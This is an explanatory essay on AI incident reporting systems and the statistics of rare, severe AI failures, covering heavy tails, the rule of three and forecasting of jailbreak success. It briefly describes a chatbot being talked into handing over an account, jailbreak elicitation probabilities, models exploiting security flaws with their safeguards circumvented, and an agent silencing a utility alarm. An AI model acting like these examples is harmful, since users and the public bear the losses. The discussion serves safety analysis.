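# AI incident reporting and the weighting of rare, severe failures

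## Incident reports and why rare failures are hard for them

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, written for people who can prevent a repeat or hold someone responsible. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the drug industry have relied on such reports for decades. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received over two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares nine safety-critical industries. AI developers, regulators and volunteers are now building similar systems.

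The word "incident" has no settled meaning in AI. Wei and Heim use it broadly, for any event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Some laws and databases include only events that caused harm. Some reporting systems exist to help an industry learn, and others to let a regulator punish. Wei and Heim found few that manage both, because people who expect a fine tend not to report incidents.

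### From event to corrective action

In a hypothetical case, a phone company puts a chatbot on its help page. The chatbot runs on a language model that the company licenses from an AI developer, and it is allowed to reset passwords. A stranger persuades the chatbot to hand over a customer's account and spends the money in it. The phone company is the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use.

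An incident can be reported only after someone notices it. Developers run automated classifiers over their models' inputs and outputs, send flagged conversations to slower and more thorough checks, and periodically search the logs for patterns the classifiers missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers and their limits, and cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The phone company's case could easily be one that a person reports, because each message looks like ordinary customer service and the first person to see a problem is the customer who can no longer log in.

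The customer complains to the phone company, which may tell the developer. If a statute covers the event, either firm may have to report it to a regulator. If a journalist writes about the event, it can also end up in a public database. The two best-known databases work differently.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection. It held more than 1,200 incidents by the time CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to treat a news article as evidence and to write one short record per event, then attach later articles, lawsuits and official findings to that record. An event qualifies only if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors record public allegations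 without ruling on whether they are true.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, leaves most of this work to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 AI-related events, which language models then sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. If most of the articles about an event read like reports of a hazard, the event takes that label. (The page puts the daily yield at around ten in one place and thirty in another.)

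The next step is to classify each incident by the type, severity and cause of harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several competing classification schemes, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole collection. An MIT tracker uses a language model to score the severity of harm in ten categories from the database's raw reports, so users can list the worst incidents first.

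Analysis means working out why the event happened. For AI agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction, Sidhu and colleagues point to a framework that separates factors in the system itself (such as its training data), factors in its surroundings (such as the tools it could use and any hostile text it read) and reasoning errors (such as misreading a request). In the phone company's case, an investigator would want to know why the chatbot believed the stranger and why it could reset a password without a human check. The answers are in conversation logs and permission settings, which the two firms have but a database editor working from newspapers does not.

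Then someone has to make changes. The phone company can take away the chatbot's authority over passwords, the developer can retrain the model, and a regulator, if it has the power, can order an audit. Someone should also check later whether the fix worked. Wei and Heim judge that these last steps, from investigation to monitored repair, are still immature in AI, where people haven't yet agreed on categories or methods of investigation.

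### Hazards, near misses and harm

A report can enter this process at different stages of a failure, which Wei and Heim call the incident lifecycle. The first stage is a *hazard*, a standing condition of the system, such as the chatbot's ability to reset passwords based on a conversation. A *situation* arises when the company exposes that condition by opening the help page to the public. If a stranger then gains control of an account but a clerk freezes it before any money moves, that is a *near miss*, and if the money is taken, it is a *harm event*. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" and reserve "incident" for near misses and harm events. They add that an incident can escalate into an emergency or a crisis, but they leave that stage aside.

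Reports of near misses are useful partly because near misses are so common, at least in medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. Another medical estimate is up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

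The two public databases classify near misses differently. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm as an AI hazard, and explicitly includes near misses in that category. This use of "hazard" is wider than Wei and Heim's because it covers both a design flaw that nobody has yet run into and a collision avoided by a metre.

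Perset and Aranda also grade incidents and hazards by severity. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A *serious hazard* is anything that could plausibly lead to either. So the OECD scheme does include an event that hurt nobody but might have hurt thousands, as a serious hazard rather than an incident.

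The AI Incident Database classifies "an alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident and harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" as an issue. Its editors count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, so they usually exclude cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a case of near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not.

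| Event | Wei and Heim | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Harm event (incident) | Incident | Incident |
| A worker cuts the power in time | Near miss (incident) | Hazard | Incident |
| The robot's own safeguard stops it | Near miss (incident) | Hazard | Usually not an incident |
| A paper shows that the robot could be hijacked | Hazard (issue) | Hazard | Issue |

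The editors' rule is reasonable, because without it every request that a chatbot's filter blocked might count as an incident. But it can also exclude early signs of a disaster. Suppose four safeguards fail and a fifth, built into the system, works. The event completed most of the steps of a possible disaster, which makes it a *precursor* and probably well worth studying, but the incident collection leaves it out by default. The collection seems to have few near misses in any case. In an early subset of the AI Incident Database, classifiers marked 41 incidents as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44.

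### Rare events and unknown kinds of event

The best-known account of extreme surprises comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In *Prologue to The Black Swan* (2007), he calls an event a black swan if it has three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. Its impact is extreme. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable, a tendency that psychologists study as hindsight bias.

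Taleb argues that surprise helps to cause the damage. If the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been reasonably conceivable the day before, he argues, aircraft would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have taken place. He also thinks that people learn the wrong lesson afterwards. After the First World War, the French built a wall, the Maginot Line, along the route of the previous German invasion, and the next invasion went round it. Corrective action after an AI incident can also be too specific to the last failure. If a phone company stops its chatbot from resetting passwords, the same chatbot may still issue refunds to anyone who tells it a convincing story.

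The prologue relies on famous examples and contains no measurements, so its larger claims, such as that a few black swans explain almost everything in the world, need support from elsewhere. Read strictly, its definition also implies that no archive of past incidents could have helped anyone foresee a black swan, because nothing in the past pointed to it. On a weaker reading, some signs existed but nobody recognised them or put them together, so incident reports could have helped. It is hard to tell afterwards which reading fits a given disaster, because the explanations have made every sign look obvious.

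A black swan is an event of an *unknown kind*, meaning one that nobody thought to list, rather than just a rare event. The theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), followed by the model's use in a mass attack, would be rare and severe, but it is an event of a *known kind* because people in the field have discussed it for years. The designers of a reporting system can put it on the form, decide who should be alerted urgently, and ask for reports of failed attempts. They can do much less to prepare for an event of an unknown kind.

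How well an incident reporting system captures rare failures depends on its rules for what people report. Wei and Heim mention that a system can invite reports of any possible problem, list the reportable types, or set a threshold based on outcome, system behaviour or breach of procedure. A list misses any type of failure that isn't on it. An outcome threshold, such as any death, catches unknown kinds of failure whatever their mechanism, but only after somebody has died. An open invitation might bring in reports of strange but harmless early signs, along with many product complaints, which Wei and Heim warn can swamp a system. Somebody also has to classify the unusual reports, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a set of technical categories that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

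Whether a kind of failure counts as known is a matter of degree and depends on the observer. A failure that one company has never imagined may be familiar to another, which is a fair argument for sharing reports between them.

### Tail weighting

The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of the range of possible losses. *Tail weighting* means ranking reports by their relevance to rare, severe outcomes, instead of by how many there are or how much harm they record.

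Suppose a national office receives two reports in the same week. One combines 400 complaints about a shop's chatbot that quoted the wrong refunds, which cost customers an average of $20 each, or $8,000 in total. The other comes from a water utility, where an AI agent tidying the maintenance schedule silenced an alarm and queued a command to stop the wrong pumps. An engineer who happened to be looking at the screen cancelled the command, and nobody lost anything.

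The refunds outnumber the pump incident 400 to 1. They also rank higher by *realised harm*, the damage actually done, because they caused $8,000 of it and the pump incident caused none. The pump incident ranks higher if the office uses *potential harm*, the damage each event would have done had it escalated to its worst likely outcome. For the pumps, that might be a town without water for several days, at a cost of, say, $50 million.

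The office can apply this ranking at three points, and they are separable.

- **Recording.** Under a rule that counts only realised harm, the pump report never becomes an incident. A tail-weighted rule lets it in because of what could have followed.
- **Investigation.** If the office has one free investigator, a tail-weighted queue sends that person to the water utility first.
- **Action.** Somebody must then decide whether to spend money on the finding, for instance by barring agents from pump controls at every utility in the country.

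Weighting at one point guarantees nothing at the next. An agency could record every alarming near miss, investigate them all and change nothing.

Other industries already do something close to this. Wei and Heim report that national and international systems focus more on incidents that are severe, could escalate, predict greater risks or hold lessons for a whole industry, while local systems can set lower thresholds and keep the small cases. The longer version of their paper (2025) describes reporting chains, in pesticides and nuclear power among others, in which lower levels can filter the reports they receive and pass up only what applies generally. The weighting then happens at each handover and depends on someone at the lower level recognising that an event matters beyond the site, which is far easier when the event is of a known kind.

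Small harms still matter. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents could accumulate and lead to a serious one, so the 400 refund complaints might be relevant to the risk of a rare, severe failure if the same faulty model also sets insurance payments or drug doses.

A harder problem is that ranking by potential harm alone ignores how likely the worst outcome was. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes risk in the usual way, as depending on both probability and severity. If an event like the one at the utility had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in the $50 million shutdown, its expected cost was $500,000 and it should get the investigator. At 1 in 10,000, the expected cost was $5,000 and the refunds should again come first. The two reports rank equally at a probability of 1 in 6,250, which is the $8,000 in refunds divided by $50 million. The office would have to judge whether the chance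 of the pump event causing a shutdown was above or below that figure, and it has no past shutdowns of this sort to count.

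## Why past incidents say little about the worst ones

The national office could choose between the refunds and the pumps if it knew how often an agent's mistake at a utility ends in a shutdown. The archive of past incidents is a good guide to frequent, modest harms. After a few thousand refund complaints, the office can estimate well what the next thousand will cost. But for rare, severe harms the archive can be badly misleading, even if it is accurate and complete.

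### Heavy-tailed losses

If the tallest person alive joins a room of a thousand people, the average height barely moves. If a billionaire joins, the average wealth may multiply. Wealth is *heavy-tailed*, which means that extremes are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. The simplest description of a heavy tail is the Pareto law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here X is the loss from one incident, m is the smallest loss and a is the tail exponent, which sets how quickly large losses become rare. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail.

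Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000. If a is 3, one incident in a hundred costs more than about $4,600, and one in a million costs more than $100,000. If a is 1.2, those figures become about $46,000 and $100 million. The median loss changes much less, from about $1,260 to $1,780, so someone who reads a few dozen ordinary reports would have trouble telling which law produced them.

When a is above 1, the mean loss is m × a/(a − 1). The same form holds above any higher threshold, so the mean of all losses greater than x is x × a/(a − 1). The worst fraction p of incidents are those above the value of x at which (m/x)^a = p, which is x = m × p^(−1/a). Their share of the total loss is their frequency times their mean, divided by the overall mean. That comes to p × x/m, or

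share of the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

The worst 1% of incidents therefore carry about 46% of the total loss at a = 1.2, and about 4.6% at a = 3.

At a = 1.2, the worst 0.1% of incidents account for, on average, about 32% of the total loss. A collection of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing none that bad. Most collections of that size will give an average loss that is too low, and a few will give one that is far too high because they happen to include an extremely large loss.

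When a is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Any real collection still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average doesn't reliably predict the average of another collection of the same kind. For the sizes of both wars and solar flares, a is about 0.8. Losses on Earth can't be infinite, so there is a cap in practice, but the average depends on where that cap lies, which can't be determined from records of smaller events.

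There is no good estimate of *a* for AI incidents. Identity theft is a possible comparison. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) reproduces a fit in which *a* was about 0.7 for cases with more than 70,000 victims. We can only guess whether AI incidents will follow a similar pattern.

Even a Pareto law isn't a safe assumption. Sornette also reproduces a plot in which 4,284 fires on US wildlife-service land follow one. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists wildfires on US federal land, over nearly the same years, among quantities that don't follow the law, because the largest fires may be rarer than it predicts. Even thousands of fires were not enough to establish the shape of the tail, and AI has far fewer well-measured losses.

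### What a clean record can rule out

Often the archive contains no catastrophe at all. Suppose a company has run an agent for n sessions without one, and let q be the chance of a catastrophe in any session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The highest value of q that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

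Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

After a million sessions without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is three in a million. At that rate, a billion further sessions would produce about 3,000 catastrophes. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the company can't establish that from the clean record alone. It would need three billion sessions without a catastrophe to lower the bound to one in a billion.

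*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a similar example. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is worded in a way that usually gets a chatbot to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

These calculations are optimistic because the rule of three assumes that every session carries the same risk, that future sessions resemble past ones, that the outcomes of sessions are independent, and that somebody would have noticed a catastrophe.

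Model updates violate the first two assumptions. When a developer replaces the model, q changes and, strictly speaking, the count of clean sessions restarts at zero. For example, a million sessions in which an agent drafted emails are poor evidence about a successor that moves money. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that the length of task an agent can finish alone is doubling about every four months, and that a customer's risk can change materially between buying a policy and renewing it.

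Sessions don't fail independently when their failures share a cause. Suppose the million sessions took place over 100 days, and the catastrophe is a faulty update that would affect every session on the day it went out. The company then has 100 trials instead of a million. The bound is about 3% per day, or roughly eleven bad days a year, each affecting 10,000 sessions.

According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could cause losses at thousands of insured firms at once. They compare this to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security software update crashed computers around the world and cost the US an estimated tens of billions of dollars. Fire insurance works partly because many houses rarely burn down at the same time. If losses are correlated and the tail is heavy enough, each new policy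 can add more catastrophe exposure than its premium can cover.

Sornette illustrates how large the error from assuming independence can be. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq share index happens about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, or about once in four million years. Yet many crashes of 30% or more have occurred within decades, because during a crash one large fall makes the next more likely. A company that multiplies the failure rates of three safeguards makes the same mistake if all three rely on the same language model.

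### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that tries to estimate events beyond the range of the data, such as a 100-year flood from a shorter record of a river. Its usual tool is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes only the losses above some high threshold u:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β stretches or compresses the tail, and the shape ξ determines its type. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a Pareto law with a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and very large losses are far rarer. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible loss. A theorem justifies using this form by showing that, for a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold come close to following it, whatever the smaller losses look like.

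To use the generalized Pareto distribution, an analyst chooses a threshold u, sets aside every loss below it, fits ξ and β to the rest and extends the curve to larger losses. A low threshold lets in ordinary events that may have nothing to do with the extremes. Raising it leaves very few data points, since an analyst who keeps the top 5% of 1,000 recorded losses has only 50.

Fifty losses are too few to estimate the size of the rarest ones precisely. Suppose the Pareto law is exactly right and 50 losses above $1,000 give an estimate of 1.2 for its exponent, a. The standard error is about a divided by the square root of the number of losses, or 0.17, so a 95% interval for a runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. The one-in-a-million loss is about $8 million at the top of that interval and about $8 billion at the bottom, where the mean is also infinite. Banks have nevertheless used fits like this to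 decide how much capital to hold against fraud and similar losses.

### Tail models for AI

One response to the shortage of AI data is to borrow from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts with the known distribution of failures or delays in an older technology and mixes in a small chance ε of an extreme one:

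F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Perrier tries this on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Picking takes 10 units of time on average with people and 8 with robots, except when the robots fail, which happens about 2% of the time. The delay then comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. In one set of simulations, replacing all three stages with AI cut the mean total time from 13.0 to 11.8 but raised the average of the worst 5% of runs from 50 to 63.

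That result mostly reflects the assumptions, since Perrier chose both the faster typical times and the rare disasters. The simulations also give conflicting results. With robots in the warehouse only, the average of the worst 5% fell from 50 to 45 in the simulation that linked the stages with a statistical function called a copula, but rose from 130 to 166 in the one where each stage moved at random between working and failed states. One of the assumed tails is also too mild, since the "extreme" forecasting errors average 3.7 while the ordinary ones have a standard deviation of 10. The method may be a sensible way to organise guesses until data arrive, but the numbers are not evidence about real AI systems.

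A second paper by Perrier, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), is pure theory. It considers a system with a control parameter α, which might stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks, and a critical value α_c. Below the critical value the loss Y is zero, and above it the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large. Perrier's theorem is that, for large y,

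P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If so, the chance of a catastrophe is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and anyone who can keep α below α_c has controlled both. Perrier then derives a generalised Pareto tail for the losses.

The theorem requires the offset to vanish, but in Perrier's worked formula it grows with y. If the offset grows, an enormous loss requires going far past the threshold, so most crossings might be survivable. The chance of a catastrophe is still no greater than the chance of crossing the threshold, because no loss occurs below it. To use even this weaker result, someone would have to find such a parameter in a real AI system and measure it.

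In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them from the AI developer Anthropic, measure how likely rare failures are. They note that a test usually discards information about this likelihood. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, may fail when a tester tries it once and still have a one in 10,000 chance of working. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability, p, and it can be estimated for every test prompt, including those that produced only harmless answers.

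Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score is roughly a straight-line function of that score. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more prompts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they forecast how effective the single most effective prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of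 magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. They also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt.

The idea matters for incident reports because p is a kind of near-miss measure. Recording how close each attempt came to causing harm gives testers data to extrapolate from. If they record only whether harm occurred, they are limited to the rule of three.

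Schwarzer and Niekum found that the same forecast can fail on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when the later prompts include a rare, dangerous kind that is missing from the test set. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no one can forecast well from the common prompts alone.

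They therefore changed the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, they instructed a small language model never to reveal a password. Highly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

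The benefit was smaller for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as when the agent was simply trained to do better. A statistical correction applied afterwards raised the two factors to 52 and 26, respectively. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

A model can be forecastable without being safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the rule that training may only push risk scores down, and kept the same split throughout, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking a held-out password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They normally keep the rule or a substitute, and with it the worst leak probability fell enormously. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and they tested the trained models only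 on the kinds of input used in training.

### Can anyone compute the chance of a catastrophe?

Even much more data would not answer Taleb's objection to forecasts of this sort. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he separates black swans from *grey swans*, which are rare and severe but consistent with a statistical model that somebody already uses. A one-in-a-million loss under a Pareto law is a grey swan to anyone who has fitted that law. A black swan falls outside what the observer can model, and Taleb holds that an "objective" probability model of it is impossible, because the same event can surprise one person and not another. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. On this view, the small probability that the national office wants to compute may not exist.

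He proposes measuring fragility instead, meaning how sharply harm grows as stress increases. The water utility could do this without knowing how often agents make mistakes. It could work out whether stopping twice as many pumps would do twice or ten times the damage and, if ten times, limit how many pumps any agent can reach.

Sornette thinks people can sometimes see extreme events coming, because he argues that many of the largest ones come from a distinct process that has to build up first. By contrast, if all earthquakes follow one power law, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop, and nothing at the start distinguishes it. Sornette uses the term *dragon-kings* for extremes beyond even the heavy tail, which usually arise when a process reinforces itself. When a material under stress finally breaks, for example, it releases many times more energy than the largest of the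 small cracks before it. Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would predict, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government.

Dragon-kings refute only part of the black-swan view, although *Prediction* (2010) presents them as a direct refutation of it. They counter the claim that extremes are unpredictable because they share a power law with smaller events. But Taleb argues that black swans come from incomplete knowledge and that heavy tails only make them worse. A visible build-up doesn't help an observer who doesn't know which quantity to watch.

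Sornette's record as a forecaster is also hard to judge. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he writes that his group issued successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. These are his own claims, and they are weak evidence without a count of the group's false alarms and missed crashes.

Modellers who extrapolate to rare failures have the best evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. Jones and colleagues made forecasts and checked them, which counts against the view that small probabilities can never be estimated. But their method applies only to known kinds of failure, because they had to name the behaviour in advance. They also had to assume a stable supply of prompts, and they checked their forecasts against tens of thousands of prompts rather than billions. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers priced their risks remarkably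 accurately by the 1970s with very little data. That is encouraging, though a price for something that almost never happens can look accurate for a long time by luck.

The disagreement affects what investigators can learn from incident reports. If disasters are small failures that kept growing, investigating small failures should reveal how disasters begin, though not when the next one will happen. If disasters have a different mechanism, even many ordinary reports may reveal little about them, and watching for a build-up would be more useful, such as agents triggering errors in one another faster than people can correct them. AI could easily produce both kinds of disaster. It seems reasonable to calculate probabilities for specific failures with plenty of test data, and to rely on limits and monitoring for the rest.

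### Are the tails of AI losses getting thicker?

Trout and colleagues argue that AI incidents show "signs of thickening tails", meaning that extreme losses are becoming more likely. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, blaming false statements by Google's AI search feature for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies have followed, and Trout and colleagues expect that some could settle for millions or tens of millions. They also point to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which have found and exploited unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser when their safeguards were disabled or circumvented.

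These are selected cases, and Trout and colleagues fit no loss distribution to them. The comparison over time works only if the Air Canada refund was among the largest losses of its year, and it may just be the most famous. Some of the later figures are allegations or predicted settlements. The Mythos models are good evidence of the harm a future incident could do, but that evidence isn't based on any realised loss.

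The largest recorded loss can also grow because there are more incidents, even if the tail of the distribution stays the same. In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, the ratio of the largest value to a typical one grows as N^(1/a), where N is the number of cases, according to *Power-laws in economy and finance*. Trout and colleagues' index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew even faster. At a = 1.2, a fourfold increase in incidents alone would make the expected largest loss about three times bigger. This is far too little to explain a rise from a refund to tens of millions of dollars, so if the cases are representative, something besides the number of incidents also changed.

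The change could still be in something other than the thickness of the tail. If companies give AI systems more important work and every loss, including the worst, becomes ten times larger, *a* stays the same and the worst 1% still carry the same share of the total. An insurer would care about either change, but only a fall in *a* would make the average a worse guide to the extremes. Trout and colleagues are more careful in the text than in the heading. They write that the upper bounds of losses "appear to be rising" and that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the extremes. The evidence supports this weaker claim reasonably well.

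A proper test would need the losses from every incident above a fixed amount, measured the same way each year. One simple check in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* is to divide the largest loss by the sum of all losses and watch the ratio as cases accumulate. If the mean is finite, the ratio should fall towards zero. To show that the tail had thickened, an analyst would also have to estimate the tail exponent *a* for separate years and compare the estimates. With 50 large losses in each of two years, a fall from 1.5 to 1.2 would be barely larger than its standard error. A fall of that size would need about 160 large losses in each year to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

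## What reaches the record and what does not

To compare large losses across years, an analyst needs a record of all of them, or at least of the same share each year. No public database of AI incidents can guarantee either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an event must pass to enter a database.

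### Six filters

For an incident to reach the record, someone must first detect it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

Someone also has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, a step called attribution. A man arrested by mistake may never learn that the police got his name from a face-recognition search. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, had documented ten wrongful arrests of this kind in the US by the end of 2024, but its list covers only cases that reached a court or the press.

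For an incident to reach a database, a record of it has to survive. If a hospital's triage software overwrites each risk score with the next one, a doctor who suspects that a score was wrong has nothing to show an investigator. The record must also reach someone who will report it, and governments sometimes suppress terrorism-related incidents for reasons of national security. The database can still miss a published report, for instance one in a regional newspaper in a language that no contributor reads. Finally, the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, a robot being stopped by its own safeguard usually doesn't count.

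Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate how many events pass each filter, but the losses multiply. Suppose that 70% of the events that arrive at each filter pass it. The share that ends up in the database is

0.7^6 ≈ 0.12

so 88 events in every hundred disappear, although no single filter removed even a third of what reached it. Real filters can be much harsher. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of the victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit that handles complaints about companies.

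The filters also change the mix of events that are recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, events are most likely to be recorded if they are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Slow harms to poor or remote communities are the least likely to be recorded. If 90% of dramatic events and 40% of slow ones pass each of the six filters, a thousand of each will leave about 531 records and 4 records. A reader of the database would conclude that dramatic events are about 130 times as common as slow ones, even though the two are equally common.

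Missing reports also make a clean record less reassuring. The rule of three assumes that any failure would be recorded. If only 12% of failures are recorded, the chance that a given use produces a recorded failure is 0.12q, and the upper bound on q rises from 3/n to 3/(0.12n), or 25/n. After a million uses with no recorded catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 25 in a million.

### Four public collections

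Besides the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, researchers often use the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The sizes below are from 2026.

| Collection | Where events come from | Size | How it grades or sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit articles and human editors choose | 1,460 incidents | Several optional schemes |
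| OECD monitor | Language models sort articles from a news service | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Incident or hazard, with filters such as type of harm and industry |
| AIAAIC | News reports and public submissions | Over 2,000 incidents | A classification of harms to people and society |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports | The same events | Cause, seven domains of risk, and severity |

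The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), and the other sizes come from Mengesha and colleagues. MIT's classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in an article about an incident when they happen to read one. The count could change noticeably if one of them lost interest or changed jobs.

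The OECD monitor is far larger, partly because it takes in more news and partly because it counts some events more than once. It groups related articles within a rolling four-day window, so news of a lawsuit or a magazine feature published weeks after an event can be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three individual cases.

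The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries about broad patterns, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. An entry can cover one person or thousands, or repeat another entry, so treating the number of entries as the number of events misses some events and counts others more than once.

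Pooling the collections improves coverage only of events that journalists noticed. Popchanovska and colleagues merged articles from the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT project into a single set of 9,705, but all three sources rely on news reports.

### Counts and rates

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = share reported × amount of use × incidents per use

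If the count of reported incidents doubles, it could mean that AI systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that newspapers have become more interested in covering their failures. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms can't be interpreted without a *denominator*, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

He considers driverless cars the one area of AI where the problem largely doesn't exist, because US regulators require crash reports and the companies know how far their cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues worked out the rate from 537 reported crashes over about 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 over about 187 million miles in 2025. Most of the crashes damaged property and didn't hurt people.

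537 / 57 ≈ 9.4 crashes per million miles

1,021 / 187 ≈ 5.5 crashes per million miles

So the count almost doubled while the rate fell by about 40%.

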